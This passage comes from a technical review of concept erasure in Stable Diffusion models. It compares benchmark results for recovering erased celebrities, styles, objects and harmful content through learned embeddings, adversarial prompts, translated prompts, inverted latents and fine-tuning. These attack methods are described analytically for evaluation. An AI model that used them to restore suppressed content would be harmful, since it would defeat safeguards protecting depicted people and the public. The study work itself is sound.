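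Pham and colleagues suggest that all seven methods perform a kind of input filtering, blocking the target's name and closely related prompts while the rest of the model can still draw the target. As further evidence, they put embeddings learned on erased models into the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, where they also produced the target. They take this to mean that erasure merely remaps the concept to new embeddings.

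If the embedding also produces Van Gogh's style in the original model, the erasure did not necessarily move the style to a new embedding. The original model may always have had many embeddings that produce the style, and the erasure may have blocked only those near his name.

Pham and colleagues' test is based on the images themselves, unlike the Memorization Score, and by this test the erasure looks less successful for most of the objects.

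### Compensating for altered keys and values

Input filtering is an especially natural description of an edit to the key and value matrices, because these matrices are where most of the text's influence enters the denoiser. Suppose u is the vector of the target's name, W an original key or value matrix and W̃ its altered version. If a new vector u′ gave

W̃ₗu′ = Wₗu

for every matrix l, each layer would receive the key and value that the name used to supply. The edit would then have no effect on this token.

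In one layer, this is easy to arrange. A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 320 generally has many inputs for each output. But every layer receives the same u′. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the key and value matrices of the 16 layers return 24,960 numbers between them, and u′ has only 768 numbers to adjust. For most edits, no vector satisfies all of these equations at once. The best available vector minimises the total error,

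Σₗ ‖W̃ₗu′ − Wₗu‖²

so recovery from the input side is normally approximate.

That protection is weak because the model can draw a recognisable parachute without the exact old keys and values, just as it can draw one from many differently worded prompts.

MACE makes a rank-1 addition to each of 32 matrices, and each addition acts through a single number computed from the token's vector. The additions don't affect a vector for which all 32 numbers are zero, and such vectors form a space of at least 736 of the 768 dimensions. Whether a vector in that space can still call up the target depends on how much of the target's content lies outside it. The finished MACE model also includes the refinement and the fusion, which can change the matrices in other directions, so the count applies only to the additions.

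Textual inversion learns an embedding at the input of the text encoder, which then computes u′ and the other token vectors. This limits the values u′ can take, but the embedding can also affect the image through the end and padding tokens, which take up information from it.

The two versions of ESD share a training objective but change different weights. With learned embeddings, the target concept returned in 65.9 per cent of images when ESD had changed the cross-attention layers, and in 31.8 per cent when it had changed the other layers. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was almost the same, at 71.3 and 70.4 per cent. One would expect this if a new embedding can largely compensate for changes to the layers where text enters the network, but not for changes to how the network processes image features.

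None of this shows how well MACE would hold up. Pham and colleagues' study predates MACE, and the three benchmarks below do not test it with learned embeddings.

### Descriptions, translations and adversarial prompts

Of the three benchmarks, only the one by Wei and colleagues covers both MACE and Forget-Me-Not. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested MACE, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not Forget-Me-Not. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested neither.

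Wei and colleagues separated a concept's meaning from its name by prompting models with descriptions that leave the name out. One prompt for "dog" describes a loyal, tail-wagging companion eager for a walk. After erasure with MACE, the model still drew the erased object from 29.5 per cent of the long descriptions, compared with 76.8 per cent for the unedited model. MACE therefore suppresses much of the concept as well as its name, but far from all of it.

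The same test is nearly useless for celebrities, because long descriptions produced the right face in only 7.5 per cent of the unedited model's images. The low rate after erasure therefore doesn't show that the erasure worked. For harmful content, the unedited model produced the target from 39.4 per cent of the long descriptions and MACE from 34.5 per cent, so MACE erased very little.

Forget-Me-Not had erased less to begin with. Naming a celebrity it was meant to erase still produced the right person in 78.0 per cent of images, down from 90.5 per cent, while its success rate for other, randomly chosen celebrities fell from 81.7 to 69.8 per cent. With long descriptions of objects, it performed about the same as the unedited model.

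Moon and colleagues covered 33 concepts and had a language model write about 10,000 prompts for each. They also translated some prompts into five European languages and generated adversarial ones with Ring-A-Bell. The table gives MACE's results, with the unedited model's figure before each arrow. The last column shows how often the model could still draw the 100 words that CLIP places closest to the target.

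| Category | Varied prompts (%) | Translated prompts (%) | Adversarial prompts (%) | Related concepts drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8 → 0.2 | 68.6 → 0.2 | 43.7 → 0.9 | 48.2 → 24.1 |
| Characters and other intellectual property | 68.3 → 5.0 | 51.0 → 5.7 | 39.3 → 3.3 | 57.8 → 38.3 |
| Artistic styles | 63.8 → 19.6 | 43.8 → 7.5 | 33.9 → 9.9 | 69.8 → 46.9 |
| Harmful content | 64.7 → 34.4 | 32.2 → 35.4 | 79.6 → 36.0 | 60.9 → 13.3 |

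MACE blocks almost every written prompt for celebrities, in every language tested. About a third of the prompts for harmful content still work, and the translated ones work slightly better than they do on the unedited model. Moon and colleagues suggest that harmful content is hard to erase because many keywords lead to it.

The last column shows the side effects of MACE's erasures. After MACE erased Pikachu, the model drew a banana in 40 per cent of attempts, down from 80 per cent. The banana in the sample image was the wrong colour, so the erasure seems to have removed yellow along with the character. The figures for styles and characters are approximate because they come from a vision-language model that was right about 83 per cent of the time on test pictures.

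Ring-A-Bell optimises its adversarial prompts with CLIP's text encoder and does not use the altered denoiser, so Moon and colleagues overstate what this attack can do when they write that adversarial prompts can test an erasure at the level of the model's parameters. A search that uses the erased model can find much more, as Chatthee and colleagues' attack on MACE showed.

### Starting from a picture of the target

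Weng and colleagues erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts. They then tried to recover the classes using prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. An inverted latent is the noise from which a model would regenerate a given picture, found by running the sampler backwards. The erased model starts from that noise.

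The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased object. The unedited model scored 96.1 with ordinary prompts.

| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the target's name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
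| Latent inverted with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Latent inverted with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

The results for learned embeddings agree with those of Pham and colleagues, and they depend heavily on access to the erased model. UCE's rate falls from 90.4 to 35.7 per cent when the embedding is learned on the original model, which anyone can download, rather than on the erased one. Adding a little random noise to the reference pictures raises the lower figure to 54.2 per cent.

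Inverted latents produced the highest rates, but these results are harder to interpret. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the alignment between text and image without fully erasing the concept. However, the starting noise already encodes a particular picture of an airplane, and with an empty prompt the sampler largely reproduces it. A general-purpose denoiser might do this even for an object absent from its training data. The rates therefore show that the erasure doesn't prevent the picture from reappearing, but without a comparison with a model trained without airplanes, they don't show that the network retains the concept.

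The empty prompt also bypasses attention suppression almost by definition, because it contains no target token whose attention the edit could have lowered. MACE and Forget-Me-Not would probably do badly in this test too, although neither the benchmark nor the attack has to overcome anything these methods were trained to do.

Weng and colleagues propose a remedy, IRECE, which uses the target word's cross-attention maps to locate the object partway through generation, then replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. When the latents were inverted on the erased model and the prompt was empty, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD and from 94.9 to 54.4 per cent for UCE. In the main description, the maps come from the unedited model, where they still locate the object. A model trained to suppress those maps might be unable to supply them.

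### The dispute over what counts as erasure

How bad these results are depends on how erasure is defined. Zhang and colleagues defined forgetting as separating prompts from visual content, so by their definition the method has not failed if a learned embedding can still make the model generate a parachute. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues set a far stricter ideal, in which the model never produces the target and retains no knowledge of it.

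Rusanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, report that for every image of an erased concept in their set, they can find many starting latents from which the erased model generates the concept. Because the space of latents is so large, they suggest that fully erasing a concept "may be intractable". If so, a test that fails a model if any input produces the concept will fail nearly every model that can still generate good images, so it won't be useful for comparing them.

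An older standard from machine unlearning avoids this difficulty. Pham and colleagues summarise it as requiring the altered model to behave as though it had never seen the data. Recovery would then count as failure only to the extent that it is easier than in a model trained without the concept. They make a similar comparison in their experiment with handwritten digits. Repeating it for Stable Diffusion would mean training a second model from scratch, which concept erasure is meant to avoid.

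Even this standard doesn't settle what a concept includes. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, and vice versa. A model that can still generate images in Munch's style retains something of Van Gogh's, but that isn't obviously a defect.

### Hosted models and released weights

The case for attention suppression is strongest where users can send only text. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse learned embeddings, choose the starting noise and keep the sampler's settings fixed. Weaker prompt grounding may then be enough to block a given concept. MACE's results on celebrities support this, since even adversarial prompts brought back the celebrity's face in fewer than one image in a hundred.

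Deeper removal would make such a service worse for little gain. Gradient ascent blocks nearly all the recoveries in Lu, Kriplani and colleagues' tests, but its accuracy on unrelated concepts is 52.2 per cent, compared with 75.0 for UCE. Customers would notice the difference in everyday use, but they could never have sent most of the blocked inputs. Moon and colleagues found a similar trade-off: of the seven methods they tested, Receler was the best at suppressing targets and resisting attacks, but the worst at drawing the other things mentioned in a prompt with the target.

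The defence doesn't work for every concept. Ordinary text prompts still produce harmful content about a third of the time with MACE, and long descriptions can bring back erased objects. Many services also let users upload a picture and repaint part of it, which provides the kind of visual context that defeated several methods. A host can add an output filter or something like IRECE, which users of the service can't switch off.

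Those restrictions no longer apply once the weights are public. Anyone can learn an embedding on the erased model itself, start from any latent and leave out IRECE. They can also retrain the model. Pham and colleagues excluded retraining from their tests because they considered it a trivial way to restore a concept, and they still concluded that erasure after training gives "a false sense of security".

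*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tests six erasure methods, including Forget-Me-Not and MACE, and reports that erased concepts often return after only minor changes to the weights. One of its two probes reverses the changes that suppressed the concept, and the other fine-tunes the model on a few reference pictures. Fine-tuning can also teach a model things it never knew, so a fair test would again need a comparison with a model that never learned the concept. For someone deciding whether to release an erased model, it matters less whether the concept was removed or only suppressed, because the model can be made to produce it either way.

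Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights are also public. A person who wants an image that MACE suppresses can therefore use the unedited model.
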